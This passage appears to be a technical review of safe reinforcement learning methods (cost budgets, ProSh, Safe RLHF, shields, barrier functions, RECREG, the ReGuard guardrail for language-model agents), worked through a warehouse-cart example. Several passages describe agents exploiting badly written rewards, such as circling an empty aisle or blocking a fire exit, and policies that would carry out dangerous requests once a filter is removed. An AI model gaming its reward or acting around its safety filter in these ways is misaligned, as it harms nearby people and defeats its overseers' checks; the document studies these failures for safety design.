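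Their solution is to include the remaining allowance in the state. With a cap of 4.8 violations a shift, the cart could spend one hour on the fast route and, with 1.8 violations left, stay on the slow route for the other seven hours. It would be certain to stay within the cap every shift, not just on average, but it would make 68 deliveries a shift, 2.4 fewer than the random mixture's average of 70.4.

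With a budget of zero, a policy meets the expected-cost limit only if it has no chance of a violation, because costs are never negative. The limit is therefore strict enough in theory for the cart's actual rule. The multiplier update works badly with a zero budget, though, because J_C(π) − 0 can never be negative. Each violation during training raises λ and nothing lowers it, so the cart may end up far more cautious than it needs to be.

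### ProSh: a shield for an average

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues developed ProSh, the shield that tracks a risk budget, because Lagrangian methods don't guarantee safety during training or in the trained policy.

The ProSh policy assigns each action a probability and a share of the risk budget. A separate *backup critic*, a neural network trained on observed costs, estimates the lowest future cost the agent could achieve after each action. The shield raises any share below this estimate. If the average of the shares then exceeds the remaining budget, the shield makes the action with the lowest estimated cost more likely until the average fits. Suppose the cart's policy would take the fast route half the time, with an expected 1.5 violations an hour. The shield would give 60% of the weight to the slow route and 40% to the original policy, which lowers the probability of taking the fast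 route to 20%.

An ordinary shield would block the fast route. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar case, in which the best policy chooses a risky action and a safe one with equal probability, to argue that safety on average requires a shield that works on probabilities. The drawback is that their shield, ProSh, still lets individual runs exceed the budget.

They prove that a shielded policy starting with budget x₀ has an expected cost of at most

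x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c)

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs and Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The starting budget must also be large enough to cover the estimated cost of the safest behaviour. If γ_c is 0.99, an error of just 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which is as much as the entire budget in four of their six tests. The theory gives conditions under which the error shrinks towards zero, but it offers no way to read off the error of a particular network. Their proof that shielding does not rule out the best policy covers only deterministic environments, where each action has one possible outcome. A warehouse with people walking about is not one of them.

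The bound has no term for the reward, so a bad reward cannot weaken it directly. It could still weaken the bound indirectly, because the reward influences where the cart goes and therefore which situations the critic learns about. If a new reward sends the cart into an unfamiliar aisle, the critic's estimates may be at their worst there. ProSh partly addresses this by switching to its backup policy partway through some training episodes, which gives the critic more experience of cautious behaviour.

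Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated tasks. On the two tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within its cost limit throughout training. On two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary, it stayed within the cost limit after a few early steps. On two harder tasks, where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, its average cost stayed near or below the limit, but individual runs could exceed it. CPO broke the limit on all six tasks. PPO-Saute, which also tracks the remaining budget but aims for an almost-sure limit, was the most consistently safe method. It earned the highest reward on one speed task but very little on the two hazard tasks. These results support ProSh as a good compromise between safety and reward, but three random seeds per task are too few to establish how often it fails.

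### The same method in language-model training

Developers also use cost limits to train language models themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer. Its predictions become the language model's reward. If one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a dangerous answer can still score well if it is very helpful.

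*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scored helpfulness and harmlessness with separate models. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a *cost model*, which gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. The training algorithm maximised the reward subject to a limit on the average cost, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training.

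Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's answers to the evaluation questions harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds. That model was Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023 with little safety training, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much the method would help a current system. Dai and colleagues' comparison with fixed penalties is more informative. They tried seven penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

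Safe RLHF originally aimed for every answer to have a cost of zero or less. That proved too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so the paper limits the average cost instead. The change matters more here than for the cart, whose cost counts violations, so driving slowly can't offset them. A language model's answers can have negative costs, so exceptionally harmless answers can offset harmful ones. For example, one harmful answer with a cost of 4 and four harmless answers with a cost of −1 each average zero, which meets the limit.

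The limit also applies to the score the cost model gives an answer. Across the three rounds, the cost models correctly classified between 84.54% and 95.62% of test answers as safe or unsafe. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time, though this was more than the 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

Two papers from 2025 change different parts of this design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and aims to provide one. It still learns the cost from human judgements of harmfulness. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, keep the limit on average cost but train the language model directly on pairs of answers, without separate reward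 and cost models, which reduces the number of models to train from three to two. They prove bounds on how far the result can exceed its limit, although for training on a fixed dataset the bounds depend on how well the data cover the possible answers. Their experiments used safety comparisons from Dai and colleagues' dataset, so crowdworkers again supplied the cost labels.

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn the constraints independently of any reward, using examples labeled only as safe or unsafe. They note that such labels commonly come from human annotators or from records of whether an attack on the model succeeded.

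InferenceGuard steers a language model's answers during generation without changing the model's weights. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, add the remaining safety budget to the state, as Castellano and colleagues did, and aim for an almost-sure limit. They require non-negative costs, so a harmless passage cannot offset a harmful one. Their theorem covers a policy that solves the resulting problem, but the practical system searches only a limited number of possible continuations. It produced safe answers 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% of the time with a model already trained with Safe RLHF. The costs in these experiments came from existing language models, so the budget limited only what those models scored as unsafe.

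## Shields and safety filters that check actions at run time

A shield has to check each action before the motors carry it out, whereas a cost budget limits an average. The check must cover what could happen after the action, because a cart that is about to break its speed limit may already be moving too fast to stay within it.

### Why the cart must brake 3.5 metres away

Suppose the cart is driving at 2 metres per second towards a person standing still, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs one second to slow to the permitted 1 metre per second, and it travels 1.5 metres in that time because its average speed is 1.5 metres per second. The rule applies within 2 metres of the person, so the cart must start braking at least 3.5 metres away.

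For any speed v above 1 metre per second, the same calculation gives the smallest safe distance d:

d = 2 + (v² − 1)/2

At 3 metres and 2 metres per second, the cart still satisfies the rule. But even with full braking it would reach the 2-metre line at 1.4 metres per second, so a violation is unavoidable. A shield that allowed every state in which the rule holds would let the cart enter this state.

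The shield should instead keep the cart inside a *control invariant* safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) defines a control invariant set as one in which every state has some action that keeps the system in the set. The cart's set contains every state in which its speed is at most 1 metre per second or it is at least d metres from the person. Full braking from any of these states keeps the cart in the set.

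A shield that looks only one step ahead brakes too late. If it checks the cart ten times a second, the cart moves 0.2 metres between checks. The shield would first intervene about 2.2 metres from the person, and even with full braking the cart would still be moving at 1.9 metres per second when it reached the line. The safe distance also depends on what the person does. Someone walking towards the cart at 1.4 metres per second covers another 1.4 metres while it brakes, so the cart has to start braking 4.9 metres away.

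### Building a shield from a written rule

Engineers who build shields usually write the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. With "near" for a person within 2 metres and "fast" for a speed above 1 metre per second, the cart's rule is

G ¬(near ∧ fast)

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits its rules to *safety formulas*, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The cart must eventually return to its charger" is not a safety formula, because however long the cart stays away, it could still return.

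Some rules depend on what the cart has already done. If the cart must stop at a line before entering a crossing, the shield needs a record of whether it has stopped. Software converts the rule's formula into a small automaton that keeps this record, and adds the automaton's state to the cart's.

The shield also needs a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule. For the cart, it needs distances and speeds but not parcels, delivery points or the task reward.

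The software then works out the risk of each action in each state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a software library for building shields, defines this as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes the action now and then behaves as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, P is the probability of reaching it, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield forbids the action if its risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

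Suppose the cart can pass a doorway at 2 metres per second or at 1, and there is a 1% chance that someone steps out 3 metres ahead and stands still. If someone steps out when the cart is moving at the higher speed, a violation is certain, so m is 1. If nobody steps out, m is 0. The risk of passing at the higher speed is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, and the risk of passing at the lower speed is 0. A threshold of 0.001 forbids the higher speed, but a threshold of 0.01 allows it.

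That threshold applies to each decision separately. A cart that passes 100 such doorways at 2 metres per second has a 63% chance of at least one violation, even though the shield approved every action. Whoever sets the threshold has to consider how often the cart will face the same risk.

### Masking actions and replacing them

Once the software has calculated the risks, it can use them to filter actions before or after the policy chooses. *Masking* offers the policy only the permitted actions, so the training algorithm must be able to handle a changing set of actions. *Replacement* lets the policy choose and then overrides risky choices. It works with any training algorithm, but the corrections can bias what the policy learns.

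A shield that replaces actions also needs a rule for choosing the substitute. The rule could have the cart always brake, take the least risky action, or take the permitted action with the highest expected reward. In some states, every action exceeds the risk threshold. The library's masking shield then allows only the least risky actions, so the agent can still break the safety rule.

The library comes with MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds for testing shields. In its lava world, agents had a 0.1 chance of slipping sideways on certain tiles, and an agent trained with only a penalty kept slipping into the lava. The researchers also trained agents with masking at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, averaging five runs for each. Both shields kept violations low and let the agent earn high rewards early.

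In a second world, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shield used a threshold of zero and assumed that the adversary would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, whereas the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary effectively. For the cart, the same approach would mean assuming that a person might walk straight towards it, and so using the 4.9-metre distance.

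These tests show how well a shield works when its model is right, because MiniGridSafe generates the model from the environment itself. For a real cart, an engineer would have to write both the model and a function that converts sensor readings into the distances and speeds the model uses. The current software also lists every state, which limits it to small state spaces.

### Shields built from estimated probabilities

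Nobody knows the exact chance that a person will step out of a doorway. If engineers watch 1,000 passes and see it happen 5 times, their best estimate is 0.5%. A shield that used this estimate with a 1% threshold would let the cart drive past at full speed. But a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so the true risk could be above the threshold.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds the shield from such intervals. The shield calculates risk using the worst probabilities the intervals allow. It also keeps a running budget for the probability of a violation, so the limit on that probability covers the whole run and not just each decision. The researchers prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit.

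These intervals can't rule out an unseen event, however much data engineers collect. If nobody stepped out in 1,000 passes, the interval would still reach 0.4%. The researchers therefore assume that people know either which events are possible or the smallest probability a possible event can have. A rule containing "never", like the cart's, needs this kind of knowledge as well as data.

The tests covered two versions each of three environments: a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95%. With small or moderate samples, shields based on best estimates often missed the required level of safety, even when the agent earned a high reward. The robust shields met the requirement whenever the software could build one, but it sometimes couldn't when there were too few samples. Agents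 using robust shields also earned less reward until more data was available.

The researchers trained each configuration three times and measured safety on only 15 episodes, which is too few to detect rare failures. The evidence that the method works on rare events is therefore mainly the proof. The samples came from a simulator, where dangerous actions hurt no one, but collecting the same data on a warehouse floor would require driving fast towards people.

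### Control barrier functions

Control engineers usually work with continuous quantities such as speed and position. Many of their safety filters use a *control barrier function*, h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. The filter limits how fast h can fall as it approaches zero, so the system never leaves the safe states.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the filter's task as an optimisation problem. If the policy proposes a command u₀, the filter finds the command u that solves

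minimise ‖u − u₀‖²

subject to h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(current state)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The first line keeps the command as close as possible to the policy's choice, and the second limits how much of the safety margin the system can use up in one step.

When the cart is moving faster than 1 metre per second, a suitable h is its spare distance:

h = d − 2 − (v² − 1)/2

where d is now the actual distance to the person. With ten checks a second and ρ = 0.9, h can fall by at most 10% between checks. This is roughly the continuous condition dh/dt ≥ −h. Since dh/dt = −v(1 + u), where u is the cart's acceleration, the condition becomes

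u ≤ h/v − 1

At 2 metres per second and 5.5 metres from the person, h is 2 and the limit on u is 0, so the cart can hold its speed but not accelerate. At 4.5 metres, it must brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or harder, and at 3.5 metres it must brake fully. If the policy's action would hold the speed at 4.5 metres, the filter brakes at 0.5 instead. If the policy is already braking at 0.8, the filter changes nothing. Below 1 metre per second, the filter only needs to stop the cart from speeding up again when someone is too close.

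The calculation at each step is simple once someone has found h. Finding h for a machine with many joints is harder, so Yang and colleagues use a simplified model that tracks only key quantities, such as the position of a robot's centre of mass. They also prove that the continuous condition carries over to a simulator that moves in small time steps, apart from an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller.

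### Reachability analysis and predictive filters

*Reachability analysis* calculates the safe set directly from a model of how the system moves. It assigns each state a margin ℓ, which is negative when the system is breaking the rule, and then finds the best outcome that any policy can achieve:

V(s) = max over policies of the minimum of ℓ over all future times

Some policy can stay safe forever from state s if V(s) is at least zero, but every policy eventually fails if V(s) is negative. The states where V is at least zero form the largest controlled-invariant safe set, so a filter based on V intervenes only when necessary. For the cart at 2 metres per second, V changes sign at 3.5 metres.

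The drawback is the amount of computation. Goodall notes that the computation required by the standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable can take 100 values, a model with distance and speed has 10,000 combinations, and a model with six variables has a trillion.

*Predictive filters* avoid calculating the whole set. They start from a small safe set that engineers have already verified and a *fallback policy* that can return the system to it. Before each action, the filter simulates that action followed by the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the system stays safe throughout and reaches the verified set within a fixed number of steps.

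For the cart, the verified set can be all speeds up to 1 metre per second, and the fallback policy can be full braking. Suppose the policy's next action is to hold 2 metres per second for another tenth of a second. At 4 metres from the person, the cart would move to 3.8 metres and could then slow down with 0.3 metres to spare, so the filter allows the action. At 3.6 metres, the cart would move to 3.4 metres, which is too close to brake in time, so the filter rejects the action and the cart brakes from 3.6 metres.

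Goodall extends this approach to systems whose dynamics are not fully known. The filter learns a Gaussian process model, which predicts the next state with a range of uncertainty, and then checks whether the fallback policy is likely enough to succeed. Engineers still have to provide the fallback policy and its safe set at the start.

### RECREG and a limit on total risk

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the same idea to rules written in temporal logic, including those that need memory. It learns a task policy to earn reward and a fallback policy to minimise the chance of a violation. Before each action, it estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and the fallback policy then takes over. If this probability exceeds that step's allowance, the fallback policy acts immediately.

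The allowances add up to no more than the total permitted risk, which avoids the problem with the 100 doorways. Dividing the risk equally is simplest, but it can be extremely strict. An eight-hour shift with ten checks a second has 288,000 checks, so a 5% limit for the shift would allow a risk of about one in six million per check. Goodall and Belardinelli instead keep a running budget and subtract only the immediate risk at each step.

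The proof that the limit holds assumes nothing about the task policy, so a badly written reward would not invalidate it. It requires the fallback policy to be safe enough from every starting state, and the shield to estimate risk correctly. RECREG's three modes estimate risk differently. One uses known transition probabilities, another estimates them by counting observed transitions, and the third learns the risk directly without a model. All three assume that danger shows up within a limited number of steps. With ten checks a second, about ten steps are enough for the cart, because braking from 2 metres per second to 1 takes one second.

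When the transition probabilities were known, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, another shield with formal guarantees, in all four environments in the comparison. In a grid world with bombs, where the required safety level was 99%, RECREG averaged 26.3 points and stayed safe in 99.7% of episodes, compared with 19.0 points and 98.5% for ProbShield. In the media-streaming task, RECREG's measured safety was 95.1%, slightly below the required 96%, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to measurement error. In the other two modes, most shortfalls came in larger environments, where estimating risk and exploring were harder.

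### A power-grid controller with a one-step shield

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trains a policy without giving it the safety constraints. The policy can disconnect a power line or do nothing. A shield simulates the next step and makes the controller do nothing if a line would exceed 98% of its capacity. The training reward still penalises overloads, so the separation is incomplete.

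In a stress test, Malik disabled a line on a small simulated grid and ran 20 episodes of up to 200 steps each:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak load (1 = line's limit) | Average shield interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

With the shield, the ordinary policy survived three times as long, but lines still exceeded their limits. The shield doesn't make safety the runtime invariant Malik calls it, because the shield checks only one step ahead and doing nothing can't always relieve an overloaded line. The cart would have the same problem if its shield acted only once the cart was 2.2 metres from a person.

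The hierarchical policy, which chooses from higher-level actions, did much better but hardly ever triggered the shield. This suggests most of the improvement came from the policy, though Malik did not test it without the shield under the same stress. On a larger grid without the added outage, the ordinary policy survived all 200 steps with a peak load of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full system. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, and its text still includes an instruction to insert the figures. Its results are therefore weak evidence for the approach.

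### What people must supply, and what they get

The strength of each guarantee depends on what engineers know before the system starts.

| Method | What people must supply | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from a known model | A safety formula, correct transition probabilities and a threshold | No action above the risk threshold, unless every available action exceeds it |
| Robust shielding | A formula, samples for every state and action, and either the possible events or their minimum probability | Total risk within the limit, at the chosen level of confidence |
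| RECREG, known probabilities | A formula, exact transition probabilities and sufficiently safe starting states | Total risk within the limit from the first step |
| RECREG, estimated probabilities | A formula, safe starting states and a bound on how long danger takes to show | The same limit with high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| RECREG, no model | As in the row above | The same limit once learning has converged |
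| Control barrier function | A valid h and a model of motion | The system stays in the safe set, if the model is accurate |
| Reachability analysis | A model of motion and a definition of failure | The largest safe set, with intervention only when necessary |
| Goodall's predictive filter | A fallback policy, its safe set, and limits on noise and disturbances | Safety with a chosen probability, once the learned model is well calibrated |
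| Malik's one-step shield | A simulator and a load limit | It blocks changes that would overload a line at the next step, but can't ensure that doing nothing is safe |

### Safety filters for language-model agents

Language models can also act as agents that buy goods, use websites or give instructions to machines. Most *guardrails* for these agents classify proposed outputs as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach ignores the consequences of later steps, and that refusing to act can also be dangerous. For example, if an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its output does not stop the car.

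They apply the methods of control theory instead. The table shows how the parts correspond in two of their experiments:

| Part of the filter | Warehouse cart | Driving agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Position and heading among obstacles | Contents of the basket and time left before checkout |
| Action | Acceleration | A text answer converted into steering | Text that selects something on a web page |
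| Dynamics | How the cart moves | How the vehicle moves | How the website changes the basket |
| Safety margin | Spare distance | Distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge | Budget minus basket total |
| Fallback | Full braking | Learned steering | Learned choice of items to remove |

The language model receives only a text description of the state, such as the contents of a web page. The filter works with the model's internal representation of that text and of recent events. Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in the world, so a shopping agent fails if it overspends, even if its messages look harmless.

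A shopping basket can also pass a point of no return. In the experiment, the agent had a budget of $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. If a basket held ten items at $12 each, the total would still be $60 after removing five. The agent would not have overspent yet, but it could no longer avoid overspending, just as the cart can't slow down in time from 3 metres.

The ReGuard guardrail is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to estimate how close the agent will come to failure and to choose safer actions. When ReGuard steered a simulated vehicle throughout, the vehicle reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller with direct access to the true state succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning and no extra training, succeeded in 39.5%.

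The researchers also compared ReGuard with a classifier they trained to recognise actions that lead to failure on the next step. Adding a recovery policy to this classifier barely helped, even though one of the recovery policies drove well when it was in control throughout, because the classifier detected danger too late for recovery. ReGuard learned detection and recovery together, so it could intervene while there was still time to recover.

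The shopping results are much less conclusive. ReGuard stayed within budget for seven of eight starting baskets, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also stayed within budget for seven, without special training.

In a third experiment, the guardrail advised a simulated driver played by another language model, so the dynamics included the driver's response to the advice. ReGuard reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so this tested only how well it could persuade the driver.

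ReGuard learns its estimate of danger, so it lacks the guarantees of shields built from an exact model. In the driving test, it recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. Training also requires a simulator that reliably shows whether an action leads to harm. Engineers can build one for a cart's brakes, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that building one is still an open problem for many tasks people give to language-model agents.

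## The conditions under which safety and task can be designed separately

A safety filter overrides a policy's unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the filter is good enough, an agent trained behind it can in the long run earn as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. People can then build the filter without knowing the reward, and a language model can write the reward without knowing about the filter. The proof depends on several conditions, and a machine-written reward can violate some of them.

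### The safety-critical process and the perfect filter

Oh and colleagues add a *failure set*, F, to a Markov decision process. F contains every state that must never occur, which for the cart means every state that breaks its speed rule. In the resulting *safety-critical Markov decision process*, the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay out of F forever with probability 1. This problem is the limiting case of a CMDP with a budget of zero.

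Let Ω* be the largest controlled-invariant safe set, which for the cart contains every state from which it can still avoid breaking the rule. An action is safe if it cannot take the agent out of this set:

A_safe(s) = { a : every possible next state after taking a in s lies in Ω* }

Probabilities play no part in this definition. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving Ω* is unsafe.

A *perfect safety filter*, φ, takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the action to execute. In every state in Ω*, it satisfies two conditions:

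φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever a is

φ(s, a) = a, if a is already in A_safe(s)

It blocks every unsafe action and no safe one, so engineers also call it *least restrictive*. The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. Full braking is as acceptable as the gentlest sufficient braking, because the policy can still take any particular safe action by proposing it.

The control barrier function described earlier does not give a perfect filter, because it changed a safe action. It made the cart brake gently at 4.5 metres, where the cart could have held its speed for another tenth of a second and still slowed down in time.

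The *filtered process* is the same world with the filter built in. The agent proposes a, the world executes φ(s, a), and the agent receives the reward for the executed action:

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The agent experiences the filter as part of the physics. If it tries to accelerate too close to a person, the cart brakes.

### Three claims and their proof

The theorem makes three claims:

- *Safe learning*: whatever policies an algorithm produces during training, the filtered agent never leaves Ω*.
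- *Convergence*: an algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
- *Optimality*: if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best return that any safe policy could earn in the original process.

Safe learning follows from the definitions, because the agent starts in Ω* and the filter executes only actions that keep it there. The algorithm converges because the filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process, provided the algorithm's usual requirements are met, such as trying each action often enough.

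The proof of optimality compares the best returns in the two processes. Any policy run through the filter executes only safe actions and earns the rewards for those actions, so it is equivalent to a safe policy with the same return. This means no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy. The best safe policy also earns the same return when filtered, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged. The best returns in the two processes are therefore equal.

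Suppose the cart tries the fast route with a perfect filter in place. It keeps braking for people and speeding up again, so it makes only 7 deliveries an hour, with no violations. The slow route still allows 8. The fast route therefore earns 70 points and the slow route 80, so training favors the slow route. With the filter in place, the cart cannot earn the 120 points that made the fast route attractive.

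Earlier work proved parts of this result. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) proved that its method preserves every safe policy of the original environment. The method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also preserves optimality, under a limit on the probability of a violation, for finite processes whose safety dynamics are known. Oh and colleagues present their proof as the first of its kind. It covers both finite and continuous states, and its link to the largest safe set distinguishes it from the earlier proofs. That link guarantees that the filter has not excluded a better safe policy.

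### What a bad reward can still do

The safe-learning claim covers a policy trained on any reward, including one that is full of bugs or gives the cart points for speeding past people. With a Lagrange multiplier, raising the delivery reward from 10 points to 50 put the cart over its budget for 23 rounds of training, whereas the same change would cause no violations with a perfect filter. Engineers can also use one filter with any number of rewards, as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same, which suits a search that tries 400 candidate rewards per task.

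The optimality claim concerns the reward as written. Suppose the language model writes a reward that gives 1 point per metre travelled, to encourage movement, on top of 10 points per delivery. At 2 metres per second, the cart misses out on 60 points when it stops for 30 seconds to load a parcel. The best safe policy is therefore to circle an empty aisle all day and deliver nothing, and the theorem still holds exactly.

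That is still a much better way to fail, because the warehouse's operators can discover the mistake by counting deliveries. Without the filter, they might discover a bad reward when someone is injured.

### The premises

Some of the premises below are formal assumptions of the theorem. Others are built into its definitions.

| Premise | What fails without it | Can a machine-written reward break it? |
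|---|---|---|
| The failure set covers every harm that matters | The claims hold, but "safe" no longer means harmless | No, but it can lead the agent to a harm that people left out |
| A perfect filter exists | Safety, if the filter allows unsafe actions; optimality, if it blocks safe ones | No, but it can steer the agent towards a learned filter's errors |
| The dynamics do not change | Potentially all three claims | No |
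| The reward does not change | Convergence and optimality | Yes |
| Rewards are bounded | Convergence and optimality | Yes |
| The reward depends on the executed action | Optimality | Yes |
| Every episode starts in Ω* | Safety | No |
| The same filter runs at deployment | Safety, if there is no filter; optimality, if the new filter is stricter | No, but it affects what the policy would do without the filter |

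**The failure set.** A perfect filter intervenes only to prevent the failures in its failure set. The cart's failure set covers only speed near people, so a perfect filter will let the cart park across a fire exit. An over-cautious filter might happen to prevent a harm that its designers forgot. Whether the omission matters depends on the reward. If the language model adds a bonus for waiting close to the packing station, and the station is beside the exit, the cart will block the exit.

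**The perfect filter.** Exact reachability analysis could produce a perfect filter, but only for machines with few state variables. Other machines need approximations, which can block safe actions or allow unsafe ones. *FAITH* applies the theorem to its own filter but acknowledges that a learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the guarantee does not extend to the deployed controller.

It is safer for the filter to be too cautious than too permissive. Suppose it holds the cart to 1 metre per second everywhere, which cuts the slow route to 5 deliveries an hour. The cart stays in a smaller controlled-invariant set, and the proof still works with that set in place of Ω*. Training still finds the best policy the filter permits, but the warehouse loses 3 deliveries an hour. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) defines a measure of this caution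 called ε-restrictiveness. An ε-restrictive filter may override an action only when a safe continuation is unlikely to exist, and a smaller ε means fewer unnecessary overrides. At ε = 0, the filter intervenes only when no safe continuation exists.

Engineers who train a policy for safety and the task together don't need to build a safety filter in advance, but they can no longer design the two separately. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy that pursues the task where its estimated task value is below its estimated safety value, and pursues safety elsewhere. The policy had almost no safety violations in tests. The comparison between the two values depends on the size of the rewards, so the method scales the safety margin to match them. If a language model multiplied every reward by five and the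 margin's scaling stayed the same, the policy would probably switch to pursuing safety in many more states.

**The dynamics must not change.** The filter depends on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are. If people start stepping out of doorways twice as often, a filter that already allowed for someone stepping out remains valid. If the cart's brakes lose half their power, a cart driving at 2 metres per second needs 5 metres instead of 3.5, and a filter that still waits until 3.5 metres to brake will let it reach the 2-metre line at about 1.6 metres per second. A reward program cannot change the dynamics, but a language model that also chooses the simulation's friction and mass, as in DrEureka, does change them, and the filter has to allow for that.

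**The reward must not change.** Eureka's loop meets this condition because each reward stays fixed while a policy trains on it. A system that rewrote the reward halfway through training would not meet it. A reward program with a hidden memory would also fail. For example, if a program gives a bonus for the first visit to each aisle and keeps its own list of visited aisles, the same action in the same state earns the bonus only the first time. Adding the list to the state solves this problem.

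Designing safety and task separately assumes that rewards are bounded, and a language model can easily break this assumption by accident. For example, a reward of 1 divided by the distance to the delivery point grows without limit as the cart approaches. A person can prevent this by adding one line of code outside the reward program to cap its output.

The reward program should score the speed at which the cart moved, not the speed the policy requested. If it scores the requested speed, the cart earns points for requesting 2 metres per second beside a person while the safety filter holds it to 1. The cart is still safe, but the training score no longer measures what it does.

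Engineers sometimes deliberately make the reward depend on the proposed action. Many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so a slightly unsafe proposal and a wildly unsafe one can produce the same movement and the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Aliasing can hinder learning because the agent gets no signal that one proposal was closer to being safe. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions.

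Markgraf and colleagues point out that this penalty changes the goal of training. With a perfect filter, the best safe policy would never incur the penalty, so it would still have the highest score. But a policy that keeps some randomness in its actions will sometimes propose unsafe ones near the boundary, so it may learn to stay further from people than the rule requires.

**Safe starting states.** If someone switches on the controller when the cart is already too close to a person to slow down in time, no policy can prevent the violation. Oh and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee permanent safety from outside Ω*. Starting every run from rest is enough for the cart. If a shove or a fault pushes a machine out of the safe set, the definition of a perfect filter does not specify which action to take. *FAITH* handles such cases by moving towards the action with the lowest predicted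 peak harm.

Separate design requires the filter used in training to stay in place at deployment. During training, the filter blocks requests for dangerous speeds, so they carry no penalty and the policy may never learn to stop making them. If the warehouse then removes the filter, the cart will carry them out. A reward that favours speed makes such requests more likely.

Adding a filter only after training lowers performance instead. The cart learns the fast route without the filter, and once the filter is added it makes 7 deliveries an hour, when it could have learned to make 8. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with the filter outperformed those that received it later, on systems that included a bouncing ball, a cruise control and an oil pump. *FAITH* stopped the policy from adapting to the filter during training in a simulated driving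 task. The policy's average return fell from 19.20 to 8.96, and its safety rate from 100% to 98.44%.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds the loss from adding a filter to a finished policy:

J(filtered) ≥ J(original) − √2 · γε√δ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the most that changing a single action can change the expected return, and δ limits how far the filtered policy's choices may diverge from the original's in any state. The permitted loss has the same form as the excess cost that Constrained Policy Optimization allows, and is just as loose. The measure of divergence is also infinite if a policy chooses from a continuous range and the filter moves some of its choices to a single exact value, such as full braking. The bound is therefore little use for a cart whose filter makes hard corrections.

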